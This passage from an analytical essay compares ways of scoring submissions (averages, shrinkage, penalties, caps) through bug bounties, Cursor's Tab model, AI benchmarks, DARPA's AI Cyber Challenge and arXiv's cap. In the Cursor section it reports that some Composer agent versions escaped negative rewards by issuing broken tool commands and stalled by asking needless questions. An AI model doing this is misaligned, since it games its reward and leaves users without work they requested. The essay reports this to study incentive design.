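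A minimum count also has no effect once an agent has passed it. The tennis ranking had a minimum of 12 tournaments, but Noah had played more than that and still gained from missing one. FIFA required five matches a year for full credit, a requirement Poland could meet with qualifiers alone.

Statisticians use a smoother version called shrinkage, which pulls a short record towards a prior, the score they would expect from an agent with no record. If the prior is μ, the score becomes

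(S + kμ)/(n + k),

as though the agent had already taken k actions with an average score of μ. With μ at 0.25 and k at 10, a researcher with two valid reports out of two scores 0.38, and one with 18 out of 20 scores 0.68. The lucky beginner no longer comes out ahead. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the same reason for the minimum count on its averaged board, which makes it unlikely that anyone wins a medal through luck on a single question.

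Shrinkage also changes the incentive. The threshold is now the agent's shrunken score, which starts at 0.25 and rises slowly. With k at 10, the agent in the example files four reports and the company gets 1.70. With k above 30, the agent files all five reports that the company wants. As k grows further, the threshold stays close to 0.25 whatever the agent's record, and the incentive approaches that of a sum that subtracts 0.25 per report. But with a large k, good and bad agents have almost the same score until they have filed many reports, so the score is less useful for telling them apart.

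### HackerOne's Reputation and Signal

HackerOne uses a running total, Reputation, and an average, Signal, for different purposes. The table combines the point values for Reputation with the rules in HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* for which reports count towards Signal.

| How the company closes the report | Reputation points | Counts towards Signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | +7 | Yes |
| Duplicate of a valid report that was not yet public | +2 | No |
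| Informative | 0 | No |
| Not applicable | −5 | Yes |
| Spam | −10 | Yes |

Researchers start with a Reputation of 100. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. According to HackerOne, a high Reputation makes a researcher eligible for invitations to private programmes, and a falling one limits how many reports they can submit in a given period.

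Signal ranges from −10 to 7, and HackerOne calculates it only for researchers with more than three closed reports. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, companies can restrict who submits to them by setting a minimum Signal, from −1 to 7, over the past 365 days. The default minimum for most programmes is zero, and only a minority of active researchers have a Signal above 3. Researchers who fall short get three trial reports to share among all the programmes whose requirements they don't meet. A valid report restores all three, but researchers who use them up without one have to wait 90 days.

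If companies close every invalid report as "not applicable", a report with conviction p earns 7p − 5(1 − p) points on average. It raises a researcher's Signal, s, only if p is above (s + 5)/12. That threshold is 0.42 for a researcher with a Signal of 0 and 0.92 for one with a Signal of 6. The researcher with a Signal of 6 would withhold even the best of the ten reports in the example.

Researchers who only want access can be less cautious, because they only have to stay above the required level. Someone with 20 counted reports in the past year and a Signal of 4 could file ten "not applicable" reports in a row before falling to 1. HackerOne also displays each researcher's percentile rank for Signal, which gives researchers some reason to protect a higher score.

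The requirement makes most sense if a few people produce much of the noise. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* classified 28 percent of reports as "not applicable" or spam, and attributed half of those to 10 percent of researchers. A minimum average can restrict that group while leaving most others free to submit. These figures explain why HackerOne introduced the requirement, but they don't measure how well it worked.

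Much also depends on how companies label failed reports. *curl bug-bounty stats*, written by a curl maintainer, calls the loss of Reputation a mild deterrent, and says it sometimes leads reporters to argue that their report should be labelled "informative" instead. Reporters have a second reason to want that label, since an informative report doesn't count towards Signal either.

Newcomers have no average. The project behind Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, began requiring a Signal of 1 after a surge in low-quality reports. In February 2026 it stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers without a Signal, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. A newcomer who finds a serious flaw now has to contact the project's security release stewards on Slack.

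## The case for charging for wrong submissions

A minimum average can keep out agents with poor records, but it gives each agent a different threshold for submitting a report and provides no way to judge newcomers. A charge for bad reports can set the same threshold for every agent. The recipient still sums the scores, so a fifth valid report earns full credit, but each bad report loses the agent points or money. If that loss matches the harm a bad report does to the recipient, an agent that tries to maximize its own score will file the reports the recipient wants.

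### How large the charge should be

Suppose a valid action earns 1 and a wrong one loses L. An action with conviction p has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p).

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that is the action threshold. A recipient who wants a threshold of t should set L to t/(1 − t). The company in the bug-report example wants a threshold of 0.25, so it should deduct a third of a point for each wrong report.

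The flat charge of 0.25 per report mentioned earlier is the same rule on a smaller scale. A valid report earns 0.75 and an invalid one loses 0.25, both three-quarters of the previous amounts. With the flat charge, the agent's expected score exactly equals the recipient's value after checking, so the two agree about every report.

The table shows what happens when the company gets the charge for a wrong report right and when it doesn't.

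| Charge for a wrong report | Action threshold | Reports filed | Recipient's value after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 8 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.65 |

Any charge between 0.25 and 0.43 gives the best result, and a charge three times too high is still much better than none. A charge of 5 has the same effect as scoring by the average, in that the agent files one report and stops.

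Charges also give agents a reason to check their own work. Suppose an agent has a report with a conviction of 0.4 and faces the flat charge of 0.25. If it files the report unchecked, it expects to gain 0.15. If it first finds out whether the report is valid, and files only if it is, it expects to gain 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.15 to the agent, and it saves the company the same amount. In the bounty model of Laszka and colleagues, checking was worth nothing to the researcher.

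The same charge corrects dilution. When 0.25 is deducted for each item, the agent with eight hours to divide scores highest by producing three items, which is the number the recipient wants.

The simplest monetary penalty is a deposit that the company refunds for valid reports. With a bounty of b and a deposit of d, the threshold is d/(b + d). A company that pays $1,000 for a valid report would need a deposit of about $333 to set the threshold at 25 percent. A $20 deposit would set it at 2 percent, which would stop only reports that the sender thinks are very unlikely to be valid, though many mass-produced reports may be of that kind. A fixed deposit also deters fewer reports as the bounty rises. For a flaw worth $10,000, the $333 deposit would deter only senders who gave their report less than about a 3 percent chance of being valid.

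### Cursor's code suggestions

In 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a penalty for wrong suggestions from its Tab model. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day, and wrong suggestions interrupt people's work.

A filter placed after the model can reduce the interruptions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions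 more likely when they lead to a reward and less likely when they lead to a penalty.

In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25 percent. These are the same numbers as for the flat charge on bug reports. The reward that Cursor actually used was more complicated, because it also took account of the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

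The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they rejected. Cursor compared the new model only with its predecessor, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from the charge and how much came from training on fresh user data.

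Training also deals with overconfidence better than charging people usually does, because a model gets more feedback than most authors get in a career. It loses reward each time it overestimates its chances, and Cursor needed only about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next adjustment. The overconfident computer scientists mentioned earlier would have kept submitting under a threshold of 25 percent.

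A charge for wrong submissions can also teach an agent to avoid being graded. According to daily.dev's summary of a later Cursor post about Composer, the company's coding agent, some versions learned to escape negative rewards by issuing broken commands to their software tools. Others put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Tab does no harm by staying silent when it has nothing useful to suggest, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a change is worse off if it does nothing. If a refusal sets the user back by s, the agent should lose s points for refusing, which lowers the threshold to (L − s)/(1 + L). With L at 1/3 and s at 0.2, the agent should try whenever it has more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

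### Exams and benchmarks that penalize guessing

Examiners have long used the same formula. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter-point for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 20 percent, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists exams that penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

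Most AI benchmarks lack such a penalty. The paper examined ten popular ones, and nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for an admission of ignorance, but under its marking guide that admission might still score lower than a fairly good answer containing false statements.

The paper proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A target of 50 percent means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90 percent means a penalty of 9. (For 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the target isn't stated, whether a model that answers freely outscores a more cautious one can depend on a penalty that neither was given. If it is stated, the best policy for any target is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the target and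 otherwise decline. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by changing the target and seeing how its answers and errors change.

Some benchmarks now subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that scores a wrong answer below an admission of ignorance. In the current version, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, the net score ranges from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

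The penalty for wrong answers has less influence on the company's main ranking, which combines nine evaluations. In version 5.0, accuracy on the AA-Omniscience questions counts for 10 percent and the rate of avoiding made-up answers for 5 percent, according to Raschka. Developers who care most about the ranking still have a good reason to raise the number of right answers, even if that adds some wrong ones.

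Readers can't rely on a model's wording to pick out its guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong (25 percent of the time) than when they were right (11 percent), but 40 percent of their unhedged answers were wrong. Some questions left out a detail needed to answer them, such as which person or place the question was about. When models answered these anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 6 percent of the time.

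Penalizing every failed attempt would be a mistake where failure does little harm. Artificial Analysis makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. This fits the formula, since L should be small when a failure is easy to detect and discard.

### DARPA's accuracy multiplier

DARPA, the US military's research agency, penalized wrong submissions differently in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in the summer of 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source software, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

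A system could earn up to 2 points for a crash proof (an input that triggers a flaw to show that it exists), up to 6 for a patch that fixes a flaw, and up to 1 for judging whether an outside report of a flaw was correct. It could also gain up to 7 points by linking submissions about the same flaw into a bundle, or lose up to 7 if the links were wrong. Submissions other than bundles lost value directly as time passed, down to half at the deadline.

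Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the score for a challenge was the sum of these points times an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. DARPA wanted to reward accuracy and to cancel out any points that a team might gain by brute force. The multiplier is 0.9999 when r is 0.9, 0.94 when r is 0.5 and 0.87 when r is 0.4. A team could therefore be wrong half the time and lose only about 6 percent of its points.

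The rules treated some repeated submissions as errors and ignored others.

| Submission | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crash proof that doesn't work | Counts as inaccurate |
| Working crash proof that duplicates another | None |
| Patch that fixes no known flaw | Counts as inaccurate |
| Surplus patch, such as a duplicate | Counts as inaccurate |
| Patch that builds but fails the software's functional tests | None |
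| Wrong or duplicate bundle | Counts as inaccurate |
| Wrong judgment of an outside report, or one that the team later replaced | Counts as inaccurate |

DARPA exempted patches that failed functional tests because programmers normally revise a patch after seeing test results.

The next table applies the multiplier to the ten bug reports, using the expected valid rate for r.

| Reports filed | Expected valid rate | Multiplier | Score | Recipient's value after checking |
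|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 3.04 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 3.03 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 2.88 | 1.00 |

The agent scores highest with six reports, one more than the company wants. But the scores for six, seven and eight are almost the same, and their order changes if the calculation allows for random variation in the number of valid reports. The expected scores are then 3.02 for six, 3.03 for seven and very slightly more for eight. An agent that filed eight would leave the company with 1.40.

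This is a weak charge. For an agent with many submissions of equal value, the action threshold is approximately

4r²(1 − r)³ / [1 − (1 − r)⁴ + 4r(1 − r)³].

The threshold under this multiplier is about 10 percent when r is 0.5 and only 0.3 percent when r is 0.9, and it never exceeds about 11 percent. The most accurate agents can add almost anything, whereas an average sets them the highest threshold. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, explains that the organisers chose the multiplier's shape to leave room for experimenting with new techniques.

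### How Theori lost second place

Even this weak penalty changed the result. The table shows the patches that counted for or against each team, and the points each team lost to the multiplier across all kinds of submission.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Points lost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
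| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Before penalties, the security company Theori led its rival Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. After penalties, Theori was 8.7 points behind and finished third. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists prizes of $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so the penalties cost Theori $1.5 million.

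Theori gained very little from its extra patches. About 20 of its 63 patches were accurate, compared with 19 of Trail of Bits' 24. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. They think the system probably generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

Theori (2025) designed its system for speed. A language model scored how likely each suspected bug was to be real, and the system examined at most the top 20 percent more closely. It then sent the bugs that passed this check to its patch writer and its crash prover at the same time, instead of waiting for proof before writing a patch. Waiting could halve a patch's value, which fell from 6 points at the start of a challenge to 3 at the end. By comparison, inaccuracy reduced Theori's total score by about 7 percent.

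Still, the teams clearly designed their systems with the penalty for wrong submissions in mind. Three systems could patch flaws they had not yet proved, and all three limited how many of these patches they submitted. Theori's waited at least 45 minutes and took account of how well its patches for proven flaws had done. Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. Four other systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all the known crashes, which helped them avoid submitting duplicates.

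No team held back crash proofs in this way. Every system submitted them as soon as possible, since a working duplicate didn't reduce accuracy under DARPA's rules. The systems did try to remove duplicates, but Lacrosse's sent more than 1,200 crash proofs for a single flaw after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory.

Trail of Bits may have been too cautious. It judged an outside report only when it had a matching crash proof, and it submitted just one judgment for the 13 reports. The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13 and got ten right. Suppose a team had already earned 12 points on a challenge from three accurate submissions. A wrong judgment would have lowered its score by about 0.05 points, while a right one would have added at least 0.5, so even guessing at random would have been worthwhile. But caution was not the only reason for Trail of Bits' low count, because its system also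 stopped scoring partway through the final.

Whether the penalty for wrong submissions was large enough depends on who has to review the patches. About 14 of Fuzzing Brain's 60 patches were accurate, as were all 11 of Shellphish's. Fuzzing Brain scored more points for patches, 68.8 to 54.3. But if a maintainer had to review every patch, and the effort of each review was worth more than about 6 percent of the value of a good patch, Shellphish's 11 patches would have been worth more than Fuzzing Brain's 60. DARPA's checks were largely automatic, but many volunteer maintainers would value the effort of a review at well above 6 percent.

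The final is useful evidence of how designers respond to penalties for wrong submissions, but weaker evidence of how much those penalties improve results. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system kept scoring through all seven phases, while Trail of Bits' system faded after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth.

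### Reliable verdicts

How well a charge works depends on how accurately submissions are judged. Suppose the bug-report company wrongly rejects one in five valid reports. With a charge of 1/3, the agent's threshold for submitting rises from 0.25 to 0.31, so it withholds the fifth report. If the company instead wrongly accepts a quarter of invalid reports, even a report that is certain to be invalid breaks even on average, so the charge doesn't deter any submissions.

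A patch is harder to judge than a crash proof, which either works or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools patch the competition's flaws, then had experts review the patches that passed every automatic test. Between 38 and 46 percent of those patches were still wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed the software's behavior in ways the tests missed.

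People can also disagree honestly about whether something is a security flaw. In July 2025, a contributor to the curl mailing list (2025) suggested that people reporting security flaws in the software project curl should put down a bond, to reduce spam. The same contributor had sometimes reported problems that turned out not to count as security issues, usually because of legitimate disagreement. A bond would have cost this person money for good-faith reports.

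The company that pays the bounty often also decides whether a report is valid. It saves the bounty when it rejects a valid report, and if it also keeps the deposit, its gain is a third larger at a threshold of 25 percent. Replies to Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, raise the possibility of scam programmes that exist to collect deposits. One reply suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity. That would remove the extra gain from a false rejection, but the company would still save the bounty.

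### Newcomers and the problem of collecting

A deposit also favors people who can afford to lose it. Suppose a student is 30 percent sure of a report that could earn $1,000 and must put down $333 to file it. The student would gain $67 on average, but has a 70 percent chance of losing the deposit. An established security firm can file many such reports, so its gains and losses average out. The student may reasonably decide not to file, even though the company would have wanted the report. Cutting the bounty and deposit in proportion would reduce the risk without changing the threshold, but it would also reduce the reward for finding flaws.

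Charges in points avoid this problem, but people can often escape them. Another contributor to the curl mailing list pointed out that someone with a bad reputation on HackerOne can easily start again from zero. A reporter therefore can't lose more than the old account was worth, and a new account is worth very little. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings were not enough to keep bad reports out.

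In August 2025, Stenberg (2025) suggested considering a contract or a deposit if moving to another platform and dropping the bounty both failed. After curl decided to end its bounty, people kept suggesting a small entry fee. Stenberg thought this would be worse than ending the payments. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, and disputes and refunds would create more work for a project that was trying to reduce it. A fee would also deter some people who had found real flaws.

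These objections apply less to a large platform that already handles payments, and an opinion piece on Bugcrowd's blog predicts that more bounty programmes will adopt deposits. Sherlock, a platform for security contests, has a rule that requires no deposit. According to a reply to Cohen's post, it pays researchers only if they have at least two valid bugs and more than 20 percent of their submissions are valid. But the rule is loose for researchers who find many valid bugs. Someone with five valid reports could add 19 worthless ones and still be paid. A fixed limit on the number of reports would prevent this.

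## The case for a fixed budget of actions

Under a limit of ten reports, the researcher with five valid ones could add only five worthless ones instead of 19. The company can enforce the limit by counting reports, without judging them, looking up records or collecting money. A limit also caps the checking any one agent can cause. If checking costs 0.25 per report, an agent that may file five reports can cost the company at most 1.25.

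A limit gives the agent a reason to rank its own work. If it wants a high sum and may file only K reports, it does best to file the K with the highest convictions. The company can then once again learn something from the agent's decision to file a report, because the agent has held back weaker ones.

Some errors that would change an agent's decisions under a charge leave this ranking intact. If the company wrongly rejects one in five valid reports, every report loses a fifth of its expected score and the order stays the same, so an agent with a limit of five still files its best five. Under a charge of 1/3, the same error led the agent to withhold the fifth report. Overconfidence also does less damage under a limit. An agent that doubles all its estimates will misjudge whether a report is worth the charge, but it will still rank its reports correctly.

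Limits also discourage dilution. If the agent with eight hours to divide may submit only three items, it spends about 2.7 hours on each, which is what the recipient would like.

### The price implied by a limit

Once an agent has used its five places, it can file another report only by dropping one it has already filed. The limit therefore works like a charge on each report, although nothing is deducted from the score. For the agent with ten possible reports, a limit of five has the same effect as any flat charge between 0.2, the conviction of the best report left out, and 0.3, the conviction of the weakest one filed.

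| Limit | Flat charge with the same effect | Recipient's value after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 1.40 |

A fixed budget also encourages the agent to check its work. Suppose the agent can find out whether its fifth report is valid before filing it. There is a 0.7 chance that the report is invalid, in which case the agent can file its sixth report instead, which has a 0.2 chance of being valid. Checking is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. Under a flat charge of 0.25, it would be worth 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175.

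This argument depends on the agent having more possible reports than the limit allows. An agent with four possible reports and a limit of five gives up nothing by filing all four, however weak they are, just as it would give up nothing under a plain sum.

### One limit for different agents

Consider a weaker agent that also has ten possible reports, one with a conviction of 0.3 and nine with a conviction of 0.1. Under a limit of five, it files the best one and four of the others. On average, 0.7 of the five reports are valid and checking them all costs 1.25, so the company loses 0.55. Under a flat charge of 0.25 per report, the agent files only the best one and the company gains 0.05.

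The table shows the company's value when it deals with both agents.

| Rule for each agent | From the stronger agent | From the weaker agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Limit of 3 | 1.55 | −0.25 | 1.30 |
| Limit of 4 | 1.70 | −0.40 | 1.30 |
| Limit of 5 | 1.75 | −0.55 | 1.20 |
| Flat charge of 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.05 | 1.80 |

No single limit does as well as the charge. The charge sets the same threshold for every agent, however many reports each one files, whereas a limit fixes the number of reports, so the threshold varies between agents. This is the main theoretical difference between them, and it matters more when the agents differ more. An agent with twelve reports at 0.6 would bring the company 4.20 under the charge but only 1.75 under a limit of five.

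Letting agents sell their places to each other could close the gap. Suppose each of the two agents has three places. The weaker agent's second and third reports are worth only 0.1 each to it, while the stronger agent's fourth and fifth are worth 0.4 and 0.3, so the weaker agent would sell two places. The stronger agent would then file five reports and the weaker one would file one, giving the company the full 1.80. But a market in places would also give people a reason to open accounts just to sell the places that come with them.

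### arXiv's two papers a month

The best-known recent limit is at arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before journal review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards but don't review it in depth. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time.

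*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains arXiv's reasons for its cap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators restrained the few who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions then doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

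The cap targets a minority of authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

Submissions to arXiv rose despite the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, but only about 1 percent more per day because October is a day longer. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so researchers can't have inflated the September figure by rushing to submit before it.

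The cap applies to each submitter and not to arXiv as a whole, so the October total doesn't show that it failed. About 21,000 people using their full allowance could send in 42,152 papers. The cap may have removed many weak papers from heavy submitters while everyone else sent in more. To find out, arXiv would have to compare the number of papers per submitter, and the share that moderators reject, before and after October.

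Avasthi (2026) makes the most direct objection, arguing that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time instead of on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days. The cap would block most of this researcher's papers, just as it blocks most of the agent's twelve good reports in the example. Avasthi also notes that rejected papers count towards the cap. That seems harsh on an honest author, but it discourages weak submissions. If rejected papers didn't count, someone could keep sending in weak ones until two got through.

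### Grant applications and conference papers

In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. The limit took effect with applications due on 25 September and exempts training and conference grants. In its policy notice, NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

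According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 percent of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications, the yearly limit. The limit could therefore stop extreme cases, but an investigator who used to submit two applications a year could still triple that number.

Applications have since reached record levels. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 applications for the May 2026 advisory councils, which consider applications after peer review. More than 35,000 were under review for January 2027 before the small-business deadlines had passed. Three reviewers each write a critique of every application, so the May round required about 100,000 critiques.

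Even with a limit on applications per investigator, NIH has had to limit how many applications its review committees discuss. Most committees now discuss 30 to 35 percent of applications, instead of the usual 50 percent or so. Applications in the middle third can still receive funding without a discussion. NIH first made these changes to catch up on meetings it missed when government funding lapsed in 2025, then kept them because of the volume of applications.

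For 2027, the AI conference ICLR limits each author to 20 submitted papers, with a separate limit for first-time submitters. Its organisers say the 20-paper limit is mainly meant to stop mass submission of very poor papers and large-scale use of co-authors to get around the limit on newcomers. They add that 20 is not a reasonable number of papers to submit. So the limit is far too high to make most authors choose among their papers.

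Some research assessments instead limit the number of works they consider per researcher. Britain's 2014 national assessment allowed up to four. This saves the assessors time and makes researchers pick their best work, but it doesn't limit how much they write. Researchers can publish 30 papers and submit the best four, much as tennis players could enter extra tournaments when only their best 14 results counted. Journals and their reviewers still have to handle all 30 papers.

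### A model of limits for bug bounties

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags compared a rate limit with two other rules in the same bounty model in which researchers had no reason to validate their findings. The rate limit caps how many reports each researcher may file. An accuracy requirement, like HackerOne's Signal requirement, sets a minimum share of reports that must be valid. The third rule deducts money for each invalid report, so it is in practice a charge, though they call it a validation reward.

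In the paper's main example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, and any report costs 1 to process. Of a researcher's discoveries, 20 percent are real flaws. A researcher who spends time t on finding flaws and v on validating them makes ln(10t + 1) discoveries and validates ln(20v + 1) of them, so both kinds of work have diminishing returns. An hour of the researcher's time is worth 1. The company pays 2.07 for each valid report, the best bounty for the company when there is no other rule.

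When all researchers are alike, the accuracy requirement raises the company's gain by up to 70 percent, compared with 69 percent for the charge and 55 percent for the rate limit. The rate limit is also the easiest to get wrong. The table gives the results at several limits; the 55 percent is the published figure, and the others follow from the same equations. A limit of 0.2 means one report every five periods, where a period is the model's arbitrary unit of time.

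| Limit per period | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Change in the company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.14 | – |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | +9% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +47% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | +55% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −17% |

At the best limit, researchers validate nearly everything before filing, and invalid reports almost disappear. But the company also loses about a third of its valid reports, because researchers spend less time looking for flaws. Halving that limit leaves the company worse off than having no limit, while doubling it does little harm. A company that isn't sure of the right number should therefore choose a generous one.

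Limits do worse still when some researchers validate more slowly than others. Laszka and colleagues added a second, slower group. With the bounty and each rule at their best settings, the charge raised the company's gain by 52 percent, the accuracy requirement by 31 percent and the rate limit by only 13 percent. The charge did best because each group could choose how much validation was worth its time. Limits had the same weakness with the stronger and weaker agents above, though those agents differed in what they had found rather than in how fast they worked.

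Limits are probably more valuable than they appear in the model. Every discovery in the model has the same 20 percent chance of being real until the researcher validates it, so researchers can't rank their findings and file the most promising ones. The model also has no newcomers, who would have no record to check against an accuracy requirement.

HackerOne combines the two rules by letting researchers who fall short of a company's Signal requirement file a few trial reports. According to HackerOne figures that Laszka and colleagues cite, these measures together reduced the share of invalid reports from 54 percent to around 25 percent. The figures don't separate the effect of the limit from that of the requirement.

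### Ways around a limit

The simplest way around a limit is a second account. With two accounts and a limit of five on each, the agent in the example files all ten reports, and the company is back to 1.00. A limit therefore works only as well as the recipient can tell people apart. In January 2026, arXiv made new accounts harder to use by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Until then, as Gault reports, an academic email address was enough.

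Co-authors can also get around arXiv's cap by taking turns submitting, because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. Five co-authors could submit ten joint papers a month this way. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

ICLR's limit closes this gap by counting every paper an author's name is on, but that can hurt people who are well within the limit. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) describes a student whose only paper has a prolific professor as co-author. If the conference rejects that paper without review because the professor has gone over the limit, the professor still has plenty of others, but the student may lose a thesis chapter or a chance at a job. The paper proves that no method of choosing which papers to reject can always avoid such collective punishment. For example, if a professor with a limit of two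 submits three papers, each with a different student who has no other, one student's only paper must be rejected. The paper proposes a method that spreads the harm more fairly.

An agent can also get around a cap by putting more into each item. If the company counts documents, the agent can file its ten reports as five documents with two flaws in each, and the company has just as much to check. The usual fix is to define the unit, for instance by allowing one flaw per report. For papers, some bundling is welcome, since arXiv complained about "salami" papers, in which researchers spread one study over several articles, and a cap discourages those. But arXiv also complained about dense papers written by AI, and an author limited to two submissions a month has more reason to write them.

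ICML, another AI conference, discourages authors from splitting their work into several papers, but doesn't cap the number they can submit. For its 2026 meeting, it treated all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another, so that a small variation on one paper would count as adding little new.

A more ordinary problem is that people use up an allowance because they have it. The weaker agent in the example fills all five places even though only one of its reports is worth checking. If unused places expire at the end of each month, an agent loses nothing by filling them with weak reports. A longer period helps somewhat, because with a yearly allowance a weak report in January may take the place of a good one in June.

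Adding a small charge to the limit works better. With a limit of five and any flat charge between 0.1 and 0.3, the stronger agent files five reports and the weaker one files one, so the company gets the full 1.80. With the charge alone, the company would have to set it between 0.2 and 0.3 to do as well. Using both therefore lets the company misjudge the checking cost by more.

AI agents raise a further difficulty, because one operator (whoever runs them) can make many copies of the same agent. Suppose three copies search the same program and each finds the same ten possible reports. If each copy has its own limit of five and they don't coordinate, they file 15 reports, ten of which are duplicates. If duplicates take as long to check as other reports, the company loses 0.75. If the three copies share one limit of five, it gains 1.75.

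A shared limit is a mistake if the copies search three different programs and each finds ten different reports, with the same confidence levels as before. The operator would then file the three reports at 0.9 and two at 0.8, giving the companies a total of 3.05, whereas separate limits would give them 5.25. A limit for each operator on each program handles both cases, if the companies can tell which accounts belong to the same operator.

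## The case for weights that add up to a fixed total

A limit on the number of reports counts a report the agent is 90 percent sure of the same as one it is 30 percent sure of. Portfolio weighting instead gives the agent one unit of weight to divide among as many reports as it likes, so every extra report takes weight from the others. The company can also see from the weights which reports the agent trusts most, and check those first.

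### Getting the agent to spread its weight

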